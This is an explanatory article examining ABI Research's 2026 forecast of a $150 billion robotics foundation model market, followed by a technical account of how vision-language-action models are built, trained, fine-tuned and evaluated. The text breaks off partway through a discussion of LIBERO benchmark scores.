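# ABI Research's forecast of a $150 billion market for robotics foundation models by 2036

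## What ABI Research forecast and what the figure counts

A robotics foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that engineers can adapt to many tasks and kinds of robot. On 8 July 2026 ABI Research, a New York firm that sells analysis of technology markets, forecast that these models would create a global market worth $150 billion by 2036. The press release, ABI Research's *AI-Powered Robotics Set to Unlock US$150 Billion Opportunity* (2026), covers factories, warehouses, hospitals, restaurants, shops and hotels, with homes to follow. ABI acknowledges that very little of this market exists today, but it is less clear about what the $150 billion includes. It has described the figure in three different ways, which could stand for quite different sums of money.

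### Programmed robots and trained ones

Most industrial robots follow a program in which an engineer has specified every step, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper, lifting, turning and releasing. The consulting firm EY (2025) describes traditional industrial robots as working in controlled, structured surroundings on clearly defined tasks, and the method works well there. It works poorly when conditions vary. The program has no step for a part that lies a few centimetres from its usual spot, or for a plastic bag that never falls the same way twice.

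A foundation model takes the place of the written steps. Its developers train it on examples of many tasks, and when the robot is at work the model chooses movements to fit what the cameras and other sensors pick up. In ABI Research's *Backflipping Robots and the Fevered Dream of Generalist Robotics*, an analyst note from early 2026, the firm likened the idea to ChatGPT for robots, a generalist that could take any request and perform any action, and added at once that this was only the vision. The commercial appeal lies mostly in soft and irregular things. ABI Research's *Physical AI and the Evolution of Robotics Foundation Models*, the fullest free text on the forecast, gives plastic bags, clothing and food as examples, and packaging, cleaning, cooking and folding as the jobs that would follow. ("Physical AI" is the industry's loose term for AI that controls machines.)

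The flexibility makes robots less predictable. Engineers cannot trace why a model produced a given movement, and a robot may do the same job differently on two occasions. ABI Research called this a critical flaw, since an unexpected movement can be unsafe and factories buy robots to do a job the same way each time. Robot makers try to contain the problem by restricting how far an arm, leg or hand can move.

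ABI's forecasts refer throughout to two types of robot, cobots and humanoids. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm built to work near people without a safety cage. Its typical jobs are stacking goods on pallets, loading machines, picking, inspection and welding. A humanoid is a robot with arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels. ABI Research's *The Global Robotics Market Outlook* (2025) put the average price in 2025 at about $32,000 for a cobot and about $135,000 for a humanoid. ABI expects every type of robot to use foundation models, including drones and wheeled warehouse robots, although humanoids get most of the publicity.

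### Who made the forecast, and for whom

Tim Archdeacon founded ABI Research in 1990 to study the new wireless industry, according to the company's profile *Tim Archdeacon*. The jobs site Built In lists 165 employees on its page *ABI Research*. ABI reports that its analysts conduct 2,000 to 3,000 interviews a year with technology makers, companies that build platforms on their products, and end users.

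Firms of this kind earn money by selling the same results several times. Clients subscribe to a research service on one subject or buy single reports. ABI Research's *Industrial, Collaborative & Commercial Robotics Research Service* also offers surveys, product comparisons and custom market sizing. The company also works for clients' marketing departments. Its analysts write whitepapers, present webinars and, according to its advertising to technology companies, supply "authoritative and persuasive quotes" for their press releases.

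The companies that pay for a forecast are often the ones whose prospects it measures. Nearly all of ABI's engagements are confidential, but the clients that have publicly referred to its work include Amazon's cloud business AWS, Intel, Qualcomm and Siemens, and ABI names all four in its public texts on the $150 billion forecast. This overlap is a reason to treat the figure with care, but it is not evidence that any client influenced it. ABI states that it does not sell coverage and that a company need not be a client to appear in its research. The firm has also been critical of the robotics industry. In its *Backflipping Robots* note, it found major signs that the valuations of robotics start-ups no longer reflected the value of their products, and pointed out that the two humanoid makers with paying deployments, Agility Robotics and Unitree, had much lower valuations than rivals without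 any.

The incentive probably has a subtler effect, on which questions ABI Research chooses to answer. The firm offers to tell technology vendors, among other things, the size of their total available market, which is the most they could hope to sell. The $150 billion is an estimate of that kind.

ABI published the forecast in three steps. The underlying report, ABI Research's *Physical AI* (2026), came out on 22 June 2026 under the code AN-6449. It has 13 pages and costs from $1,950. The press release followed on 8 July. On 22 July ABI released a 23-page presentation for chipmakers and cloud computing providers, also titled *Physical AI* (2026) and also priced from $1,950. ABI says it covers the fastest-growing revenue opportunities up to 2036 and assesses the threats from China, open-source software and falling chip prices. The starting price probably covers only one user, since a Korean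 reseller offers a companion presentation, ABI Research's *Humanoid Robots*, at $1,950 for one user and $3,900 for a whole company.

### Where the $150 billion would come from

ABI has published four amounts for 2036, which add up to $94 billion. The remaining $56 billion, more than a third of the total, has no public breakdown.

| Where the robots would work | ABI's figure for 2036 | Share of the total |
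|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $30 billion | 20% |
| Restaurants, retail and hospitality | $27 billion | 18% |
| Warehousing and logistics | $21 billion | 14% |
| Healthcare | $16 billion | 11% |
| No published split | $56 billion | 37% |
| Total | $150 billion | 100% |

The contents list of the July presentation suggests which industries make up the gap. After the industries with published figures, it lists agriculture, construction, oil and gas, and mining under one heading, then defence, then the home. Their prospects differ widely. Defence already has buyers, and ABI Research called it the largest and most immediate growth sector for robotics as a whole in *Defense Demand Reshapes Near-Term Robotics Market*, from spring 2026, with millions of military drones on the way from Western suppliers and world defence budgets above $2.4 trillion a year.

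In *Humanoid Robots* (2026), an article of 25 August, ABI Research judged a mass market for humanoids, especially in the home, to be at least a decade away, which means August 2036 at the earliest. Simpler household machines could arrive sooner, but if a large part of the $56 billion comes from homes, the total depends on a market that ABI expects to open around the last year of the forecast or later. The number is much safer if most of the $56 billion comes from defence. The public texts don't show how much comes from either.

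### A possible market and an expected one

ABI labels both the total and the four published amounts "TAM", for total addressable market, which means the yearly sales if every suitable customer bought. Expected sales are smaller because only some of those customers will buy by a given date. For example, if a million warehouses could each use a robot service that costs $10,000 a year, the total addressable market is $10 billion. If 3% of them sign up, yearly sales are $300 million.

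An addressable market can be far larger than actual sales, as it is for humanoids. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), a trade-press summary of another market study, puts the addressable market at 25 million humanoids a year, worth $2 trillion, or $80,000 each, but forecasts limited uptake in the short to medium term. ABI estimates that humanoid sales in 2025 were $70 million, about 0.0035% of that potential.

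Turning ABI's $150 billion into a sales forecast would require the share of suitable customers that ABI expects to buy by 2036, which the firm has not made public. ABI has also blurred the distinction between addressable market and sales. Its press release opens with a market "worth" $150 billion, which most readers will take to mean actual spending, and first uses the abbreviation TAM (total addressable market) two paragraphs later, without explaining it. ABI introduces its longer free text as an account of revenue forecasts and adoption timelines, but then gives the $150 billion as a TAM. Perhaps the analysts did allow for slow adoption and used the term loosely. In the ordinary sense of the term, though, $150 billion is a ceiling on sales in 2036, and actual sales would be lower, possibly far lower.

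### Models, chips or whole robots

ABI describes the sales covered by the $150 billion ceiling in three ways. The press release describes a "global market" that the models create. The longer text forecasts the total addressable market (TAM) "for robotics foundation models". For the chip and cloud companies, ABI calls the same sum an "RFM-enabled robotics ecosystem opportunity", where RFM stands for robotics foundation model. A few lines below that phrase, on the same page, the contents list of the July presentation includes a heading for the "Robotics Foundation Model TAM".

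The differences matter because robotics is a chain of separate businesses. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chain as running from foundation models and software through hardware components and robot makers to end users. ABI's figure could cover only the foundation models or also include businesses further along the chain.

Taken literally, a market for foundation models consists of what customers pay for the models in licence fees, subscriptions or usage charges. The chip company NVIDIA, for example, offers its robot model GR00T N1.7 in early access under a commercial licence. This literal reading is the narrowest and makes the forecast by far the most ambitious, because software alone would have to bring in the full $150 billion.

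A wider count would add the chips that run the models inside the robots and the cloud computing that trains them. ABI's press release discusses both at length, and a presentation for chip and cloud vendors would make little sense if the total excluded their sales. ABI Research's *Robotics Semiconductors Revenue by Application* forecasts that chips of every kind, for robots of every kind, will bring in $1.47 billion in 2026 and $4.9 billion in 2035. The 2035 figure is about 3% of $150 billion, though the comparison is rough because the chip forecast is for actual sales and ends a year earlier. Models and cloud services would still have to supply nearly all the rest. This wider count could also include the same dollar twice, when a model developer rents computers from a cloud provider and passes the cost on to its customers.

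The widest reading of the figure includes sales of the robots themselves, and the phrase "RFM-enabled robotics" fits this reading best. It also makes the figure easiest to believe, because ABI already expected sales of all robots to reach $111 billion by 2030. But much of the $150 billion would then go to arms, motors, wheels and batteries, some of it from customers who would have bought a robot anyway, and model developers would receive only a share.

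ABI's breakdown does not show whether the $150 billion covers only the models or something wider, because it sorts the money by the industry that spends it, not by what the industry buys. The wording of the fullest free text suggests the models alone, but the size of the sum and the audience for the July presentation suggest something wider. Anyone who quotes the $150 billion as future income for companies that build robot models is assuming that it covers only the models, which ABI's public texts do not firmly support.

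### The expected order of adoption

ABI Research is more definite about the order of adoption than about the size of the market. George Chowdhury, the principal analyst behind the forecast, expects adoption to pick up first where buyers can most easily prove safety, repeatability and a return on investment, which means cobots and industrial sites, with busy public places and private homes later. ABI Research expects small and medium-sized manufacturers to move more slowly than large ones because they lack data systems and specialist firms to install the robots. Hospitals would start with administrative and support work, and restaurants, shops and hotels with tasks behind the scenes. Oil and gas, mining, construction and agriculture would adopt the models later, once the models deal better with unpredictable surroundings.

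Which industry leads is less settled than the press release suggests, because ABI named three different front-runners within about half a year. The press release called manufacturing the leading near-term opportunity. A few months earlier, the *Backflipping Robots* note saw much higher near-term potential in warehouses and described the scope for adding such models to existing factory robots as severely limited. In spring, ABI ranked defence first. Some of the difference is a matter of definition, since the defence note was about robots in general, and a new kind of robot is easier to introduce on a new production line than on an existing one. One might also expect such differences in a market with so few sales to go by.

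ABI Research says the market "remains immature", with most activity in research and development and the significant progress due in the 2030s. In April 2026 it found little evidence of large deployments that earned revenue from GR00T or from Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models that simulate the physical world. Customers were using them mainly for research, pilot projects and narrow demonstrations. The firm had sounded more confident the year before. *Embodied AI Ushers in a New Robotics Era*, its announcement of a 2025 report, described AI-equipped industrial robots and cobots as mature enough for widespread adoption, and Chowdhury counted "emerging Robotics Foundation Models" among the technologies that could now deliver. That claim also covered several older and simpler kinds of AI, so it does not flatly contradict the more cautious 2026 finding, which concerns foundation models specifically.

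### What ABI left out of the public texts

None of the free material gives the number of robots behind the $150 billion, or the price a customer would pay for a model, chip or robot. ABI estimates that businesses deployed about 1.5 million robots in 2025, but it has published no matching count for 2036. It also gives no starting figure for 2026, so outsiders can't calculate the growth rate behind the forecast.

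The method is also missing, and neither the report nor the presentation has a heading for method or assumptions in its contents list. A forecaster might count the workers whose tasks robots could take over and multiply by some fraction of their wages, or start from expected robot sales and add a charge for software. These methods could give very different totals. ABI sells spreadsheets of detailed market data for industrial robots, cobots, mobile robots and robot chips, but its August 2026 catalogue has none for foundation models.

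ABI also gives no range around the $150 billion figure. Its August article on humanoids does describe three scenarios: humanoids spread through the whole economy, they stay mostly in industry and commerce, or the technology stalls and the number of companies falls from about 200 to 25. ABI considers the second scenario the most likely. In it, AI models fail to settle customers' doubts about humanoids' deployment costs, safety, ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and reliability on familiar ones. The $150 billion covers many robots besides humanoids, but Chowdhury's case for it depends on models getting better at unfamiliar tasks, and ABI has given no figure for a scenario in which they improve too slowly.

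## How the models turn pictures and instructions into movement

Most robotics foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot movements. A model's value to a business depends largely on how much work it takes to teach it that business's tasks. The amount of work depends on how the model produces movement and what it has already learned. Towel folding is a good example because the fixed programs of ordinary industrial robots can't handle cloth, and several companies have taught robots to fold it.

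### From camera images to one second of movement

Developers build a VLA on top of a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text from the web that can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential VLA of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. The model combines an existing vision-language model of 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) with a smaller network of 300 million parameters that specialises in movement.

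Suppose a two-armed robot stands at a table with a crumpled towel on it, and someone types "fold the towel". The model receives two or three camera images, the instruction, and the current position of every joint. Software converts these into lists of numbers in the same format, so the model can connect the word "towel" with the part of the image that shows it.

The model then outputs an action chunk, a short run of future movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the whole process as

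π(A_t | o_t), where A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}] and o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t]

- t is the present moment, counted in time steps.
- o_t is what the robot observes at that moment: the camera images I_t, the instruction ℓ_t and the joint positions q_t.
- A_t is the action chunk. It contains H movements, starting with a_t.
- π is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible chunk. The upright bar means "given".

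In π0, a chunk contains 50 movements (H = 50). At the robot's maximum rate of 50 movements a second, a chunk lasts one second. On an arm that accepts only 20 movements a second, it would last two and a half seconds. If the robot has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, each movement consists of 14 numbers and a chunk consists of 700.

Robots rarely carry out a whole chunk. In *π0.7*, a paper on a later Physical Intelligence model, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had their robots make 15 or 25 of the 50 movements and then switch to a new chunk based on newer images. At 50 movements a second, the robots switched every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If a corner of the towel slips out of the gripper, the robot soon gets movements based on the towel's new position.

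The policy learns a probability distribution over actions because some operators start folding a towel from the left edge and others from the right. A model that learned the average would reach for the middle of the towel and grasp neither edge. Much of the design work on VLAs aims to avoid this averaging without making the model too slow.

### Tokens, flow matching and regression

Google DeepMind's RT-2, the first VLA, appeared in 2023 and output movements as text. Its developers divided the range of each movement value into bins and assigned each bin a token, the unit in which language models read and write. For example, 200 bins across a 180-degree range would cover 0.9 degrees each. The method needs no new components, since a language model already outputs tokens, but it works poorly for quick, delicate movements and is slow. At one token per number, a one-second chunk of 700 numbers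 would take 700 tokens, which the model has to generate one at a time. RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and produced one to three outputs a second. A later method called FAST compresses the movements before turning them into tokens, and models that use it train up to five times faster than comparable ones.

According to Kadam and Parsa, the most advanced systems now use flow matching by default. This method starts from random numbers and adjusts them, in a few steps, until they form a sensible movement. To train it, the computer takes a chunk A that a person has demonstrated and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

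A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The proportion τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture and the observation, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration, A − ε. Writing v for its prediction, training reduces the squared error

‖v(A^τ, o_t) − (A − ε)‖²

At the towel there is no demonstration to aim for. The model therefore begins with fresh noise and repeatedly moves a small distance δ in the direction it predicts:

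A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ · v(A^τ, o_t)

π0 takes ten steps of δ = 0.1. Consider just one of the 700 numbers, the angle of an elbow, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the demonstrated value is 0.8 and the random one is −0.2, the direction to learn is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. At τ = 0.3 the mixture is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = 0.1. A perfectly trained network would add 0.1 at each step and arrive at 0.8 after ten. (Black and colleagues print the direction with the opposite sign, ε − A, which would lead away from the demonstration under their own stepping rule. *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026), which builds on the same method, has A − ε.)

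The random start solves the averaging problem. Some starting points lead to a fold from the left and others to a fold from the right, so the model can learn both without blending them.

Each step takes computing time, so developers have been reducing the number of steps. π0.7 takes five. *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes four, in a model with 552 billion parameters, about ten times the size of RT-2. The method in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) needs only one because it starts from the robot's last ten movements instead of from noise, and those are usually much closer to the movements that should come next.

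The simplest alternative is direct regression, in which the model outputs all the numbers of a chunk in one pass and training penalises their distance from the demonstrated ones. OpenVLA-OFT, a recipe for retraining the open model OpenVLA, uses regression with action chunks and generates movements 26 times as fast as the original. Kadam and Parsa rate regression as the fastest method and recommend it for training on one narrow job. But it brings back the risk of averaging. If half the operators fold from the left and half from the right, any point in between has the same average distance from the demonstrations as either edge. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model that avoids this in one part by proposing several chunks at once, with training correcting only the proposal nearest to the demonstration.

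### Slow reasoning and fast movement

A large model can work out what "fold the towel" involves, but it is too slow to guide a gripper from moment to moment, so many developers pair it with a faster model. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a vision-language model processes the scene ten times a second and passes its results, as a list of numbers, to a movement model that outputs 120 movement commands a second. NVIDIA trained the two together so that the first would produce numbers the second could use.

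Other designs put the next step into words. Kadam and Parsa split the policy into two parts for these systems:

π(A_t | o_{0:t}) = π_low(A_t | I_t, q_t, z_t) · π_high(z_t | I_{0:t}, ℓ_t)

Here z_t is the intermediate step, such as "pick up the two near corners". The high-level model, π_high, uses the instruction and the images from the start until now (the subscript 0:t) to choose this step. The low-level model, π_low, turns it into movements. People can read the intermediate step, which makes mistakes easier to find, and in some systems they can correct it while the robot works.

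Instructions in words leave out many details, such as the angle at which to grip a hem, so Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence added a third model that generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It generates new pictures whenever the step changes, or after four seconds if the step has not changed.

Robots commonly run slow and fast processes side by side. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, gives the example of a drone that updates its map about twice a second, its route ten times a second and its flight controls 200 times a second. In robots that run on VLAs, too, a simple controller below the model drives the motors towards each target position.

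Action chunks let a slow model produce smooth motion. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes typical timing for π0, in which the robot requests a new chunk every half second and the computer takes up to a tenth of a second to produce it. A robot that waits for each new chunk stops briefly at the end of the last one. If the computer works on the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, the pause disappears, but the arms may jerk. At 50 movements a second, the robot makes five more movements during that tenth of a second, so the new chunk starts from a position the arms have already left and may even begin a different fold.

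Real-time chunking prevents the jerk. The robot will make some movements before the new chunk is ready. The technique holds those fixed, and the model fills in the rest so that they continue smoothly. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds. The robot still acts on slightly old pictures, which matters little unless something is moving, such as a glass sliding off a table.

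### Models that also predict what the cameras will see

The recorded movements that train a VLA are nearly its only lessons in physics. The web images and text behind its vision-language model contain plenty about what towels are but little about how one sags when a gripper lifts it by a corner. World-action models tackle this by starting from a model that generates video. They predict what the robot will see next together with the movements that bring it about:

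p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t | o_t, ℓ_t)

In this formula, p is a probability, O_{t+1:t+k} is the next k camera frames, and the other symbols mean the same as before. For the towel, the model would predict a short video of the cloth rising and folding over, along with the matching arm movements.

World-action models are commercially attractive because much of their training can come from ordinary video, which contains no record of joint positions. DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, learned from about 500 hours of varied robot recordings, a twentieth of what π0 used. It adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of unstructured practice recordings, and its average progress on unfamiliar tasks was more than twice that of leading VLAs. After each chunk, the system replaces the predicted frames with real camera images to keep errors from building up. Some world-action models can also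 compare possible futures before the robot moves. Cosmos Policy, for instance, predicts how promising each future state is.

Video models need a lot of computing power, however. DreamZero's developers had to make it 38 times faster to reach about seven outputs a second. Kadam and Parsa also find world-action models weaker than VLAs at understanding language and reasoning about it. They expect the strongest systems to combine the two approaches. π0.7 already does this in part by using generated pictures.

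### Where the training data comes from

Language models learned from text that people had already written. No comparable collection of robot movement data existed, so developers have had to create one.

| Source of the recordings | Model | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| People operating robots by remote control | π0 | About 10,000 hours |
| People operating robots by remote control | LingBot-VLA | About 20,000 hours |
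| Video of people at work, from their own viewpoint | GR00T N1.7 | 20,000 hours |
| People working with handheld grippers | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 hours |
| Simulation | Qwen-VLA | 7.2 million simulated runs |

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, gives the most useful recordings because they contain exactly the joint positions the model must learn to output. But it is slow, and one person working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to record the 10,000 hours used to train π0, even with no time lost to setup. Those recordings cover 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, and Black and colleagues added public recordings from 22 other types of robot.

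For the first part of Xiaomi's much larger collection, people without robots used handheld grippers fitted with sensors to do ordinary tasks in homes, shops, offices and factories, while cameras recorded the scene. A vision-language model then described how the scene changed in each short clip, processing all 100,000 hours in about two weeks. The researchers still needed roughly 10,000 more hours, most of them from robots, to adapt Xiaomi's model to robot arms and to commands such as "tidy the sofa", so the handheld recordings supplemented teleoperation but did not replace it.

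Video of people is even cheaper to collect, but it shows a hand without giving joint positions. For GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA described both human and robot movements as changes in the position of the hand or gripper, so that both could train one model. Simulation can produce almost unlimited practice. GR00T N1 learned partly from 780,000 simulated runs and about 300,000 more made by a video generator. Kadam and Parsa arrange all these sources by a trade-off in which more plentiful data is less specific to the robot that will do the job.

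Robots also produce their own data, but it includes failures that ordinary imitation would copy. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is at work, the prompt specifies high speed, quality 5 and no mistakes. To test this, the researchers trained eight laundry-folding models, four with the labels and four without, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. Performance kept improving as worse recordings were added with labels, but could decline when the labels were left out. Labelling therefore makes cheap, flawed data usable for companies that already have robots at work.

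### How much more data helps

Kadam and Parsa report that LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its developers increased the training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation, so extra data was still helping at twice the amount used to train π0. Their survey doesn't give the size of the gains, so it can't be used to estimate how many more hours a reliable robot would need. It is also unclear whether the model improved because of the additional hours themselves or the variety that came with them.

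Xiaomi's researchers measured the effect by training versions of their model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of handheld recordings. They gave each version the same robot training, then tested it on four household jobs in rooms and with objects that were new to the models. Without any handheld recordings, the robot succeeded in 26% of attempts. An eighth of the recordings, about 2,500 hours, raised this to 53%, and the full amount raised it to 75%. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added six percentage points. Success also rose with model size, from 61% at 2.6 billion parameters to 79% at 10.5 billion.

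The researchers see no sign of a limit, but each gain requires twice as much data as the one before. The last doubling reduced failures by about a fifth, from 31% to 25% of attempts. At that rate, getting failures down to 1% would take about 15 more doublings and over 600 million hours of recordings. No one has tested the trend anywhere near that far, so this calculation is only an illustration. It suggests that broad training gives a robot a good start on many jobs, but that making it dependable at any one of them will require other methods.

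Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on short tasks that were new to both, although both were trained on the same amount of data. A developer who wants a model to handle new customers' tasks may therefore gain more from recording a thousand different tasks than from spending another year recording tasks with towels.

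### Teaching a new job

Developers usually teach a model a new job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For π0, the simplest jobs took five hours of demonstrations and the hardest 100 or more. Towel folding counted as easy because the model had already learned from recordings of shirt folding. A job unlike any in the earlier training data needs more demonstrations. For an earlier Xiaomi model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), researchers recorded 400 hours of towel folding and 338 hours of taking Lego models apart.

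The amount of demonstration data needed to learn a new job has since fallen. Xiaomi's newer model learned four jobs that were absent from its earlier robot recordings, with nine hours of demonstrations for each. The jobs included refilling a printer with paper and loading a washing machine. The model succeeded in 75% of attempts on average, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, given the same amount of data. The gap is wide, but the tests included only ten attempts per job.

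Physical Intelligence now offers this process as a service, at least in a trial version. In October 2026 the company opened its newest models to outside developers through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a customer uploads demonstrations, starts the fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and runs the finished model over the internet. The customer then tests the robot and records new demonstrations of the situations where it fails. For example, if the robot has trouble with towels in a tangled heap, the next demonstrations should show how to handle them.

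With the loop, customers don't have to build their own training systems, but they still have to record the demonstrations and run the tests. The robot maker Almond used the loop for four days to get a model for smoothing the rough edges of small parts. Physical Intelligence does not give a success rate for this task. Some early users had trouble with their network connections.

Demonstrations have a built-in limit, because a robot that only imitates will at best match the people it learned from. To go further, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, let robots learn from their own attempts. Their method, RECAP, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of what it does. For towel folding it would go like this:

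1. The robot folds towels, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert may take over by remote control to correct a serious mistake.
2. A separate model, the value function, learns to estimate from the images how many time steps remain until the towel is folded. Failed attempts count as extremely long.
3. The computer checks whether each stretch of movement brought the end closer than expected. If the estimate was 400 steps and falls to 300 after 50 steps of work, the robot has gained 400 − (50 + 300) = 50 steps. This gain is called the advantage. If the towel slips and the estimate rises to 420, the advantage is 400 − (50 + 420) = −70.
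4. The model trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a label on each stretch that gives its advantage as positive or negative. The expert's corrections always count as positive. Afterwards, the robot works with the label set to positive.

On the hardest jobs, folding many kinds of laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved failures compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. It can also correct a specific fault. A robot that had often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down got it right 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

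A few hundred attempts are a small effort for an improvement of this size compared with another 10,000 hours of general training, but they still take robot time and human work. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round took 600 attempts without help and 360 with an expert standing by. That would be 160 hours of robot time per round if every attempt had run to the ten-minute limit. Speed on this job fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. People also had to judge each attempt and reset the scene, and all of this work was for one job.

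### Learning a job without examples of it

A model can sometimes use a skill it learned on one robot to control another, without further training. Ai and colleagues tested this with laundry. They had collected most of their folding data on small, light arms and none on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control remotely. π0.7 nevertheless folded towels and shirts with the UR5e arms. The small robot's operators had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but the model made the larger arms grip from straight above, which suits their shape better.

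For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators folded shirts on the same arms by remote control, also for the first time. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the model in 80%. On average, the operators completed 90.9% of the task and the model 85.6%. This is a fair comparison of first attempts, but the operators would presumably have improved with practice. π0.7 had also learned other jobs on UR5e arms, so only the combination of robot and job was new. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much data, they can't always tell whether a task is truly unfamiliar. They put success at 60% to 80% for unfamiliar jobs and combinations, and often above 90% for familiar ones.

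A company could still save money by recording demonstrations on cheap, light arms and using the skill on industrial ones, where recording costs far more. π0.7 can also learn longer jobs from spoken guidance, without anyone operating the arms. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time, and the researchers then trained a high-level model on those instructions so that the robot could do the job alone.

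Skild AI, a company in Pittsburgh, announced in August 2026 that its S1 model could learn a new and complex task from a single video (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans 2027 rollout for S1 general-purpose robot brain*). The best customer example that its cofounder Abhinav Gupta offered was an NVIDIA factory in Houston, where Skild's previous model needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy. With S1, the company used three hours of data, and the robot now reaches 98.9%. That is a large saving, but the factory work still seems to have needed more than one video. Skild expects S1 to be ready for customers to install in 2027.

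### The price of a new task and the size of the market

The size of ABI's addressable market depends on how many businesses count as suitable customers, and that depends largely on the cost of teaching a new task.

If an hour of demonstrations costs $50 for the operator and the robot together, the 400 hours of towel folding that Xiaomi first recorded would cost $20,000, well over half of ABI's average price for a cobot. Nine hours would cost $450. The $50 price is an assumption, but the comparison does not depend much on it. If the robot saves its owner $5,000 a year, 400 hours of teaching would pay for itself in four years, and nine hours would do so in about five weeks.

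A large laundry company could manage with either amount of teaching, because it would spread the work over hundreds of robots that all fold towels. A model developer could likewise teach a common job once and sell the result to everyone. A workshop that makes 30 different brackets in small batches has no one to share the work with and would have to repeat it for each bracket. This is another reason to expect, as ABI does, that small and medium-sized manufacturers will adopt the models later than large ones. If each new job still takes a lot of teaching, the market will consist mainly of common jobs at big companies, many of which ordinary automation can already do. If a few hours or a single video is enough, the market will also include the millions of small, changing jobs that have never been worth programming.

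Demonstrations are only part of the training a robot needs, though. After nine hours of demonstrations per job, Xiaomi's robot failed one time in four, and most businesses would need to give it more correction and practice before they could leave it to work alone.

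## How often the robots succeed

The more often a robot repeats a job, the more correction it needs. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported 96% success for a humanoid that picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz. At that success rate, a robot that picks up one item every ten seconds would fail on about 115 of its 2,880 picks in an eight-hour shift.

| Success per pick | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Chance that 20 picks in a row succeed |
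|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 115 | 4 minutes | 44% |
| 99% | 29 | 17 minutes | 82% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 98% |

The last column matters for long jobs. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one step doesn't affect the next, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot would complete a twenty-step job with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real steps do affect each other. A badly laid towel makes the next fold harder, while a robot that notices a mistake can sometimes undo it. The formula still helps explain why a robot that is good at each step can be unreliable over a whole chore.

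A single video is weak evidence of how often a robot succeeds. The humanoid maker Figure filmed a robot running its Helix 02 model unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without help. A robot that got 99% of its actions right would manage this in 54% of attempts, and one that got 95% right would do so in about one attempt in 23, so either could have produced the video. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that there was no information on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took.

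### Success, speed and human help

Buyers also care about speed. A robot that attempts 60 towels an hour and folds 90% of them correctly produces 54 good folds, while one that attempts 40 and gets 99% right produces about 40. A laundry might prefer the faster robot, since a bad fold only needs refolding. A hospital that wanted a robot to sort medicines would choose the more accurate one.

How often a person must step in can matter more than either number. Some failures waste only the few seconds the robot needs to try again. But if each failure on the picking line took a worker two minutes to fix, a robot with a 96% success rate would occupy the worker for almost half the shift, so one person could look after at most two robots. At 99% the limit would be eight robots, and at 99.9% about 80. The real limits would be lower because two robots sometimes fail at once.

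These ratios of robots to attendants largely determine whether a company counts as a suitable customer in a forecast like ABI's. A warehouse that replaces two pickers with two robots and one attendant saves one wage, which must cover the robots, software and upkeep. With one attendant for 80 robots, nearly all the pickers' wages can go toward those costs.

### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

Researchers often compare models in simulation, where tests are cheap and easy to repeat. One of the most common benchmarks is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Kadam and Parsa report that the OpenVLA-OFT recipe raised OpenVLA's average LIBERO score from 76.5% to 97.1%.

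Such a score is misleading because the test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations used for fine-tuning. A model can score well by memorising where the objects are and repeating the movements that worked there. Two groups of researchers tested this in 2025 by changing the scenes.

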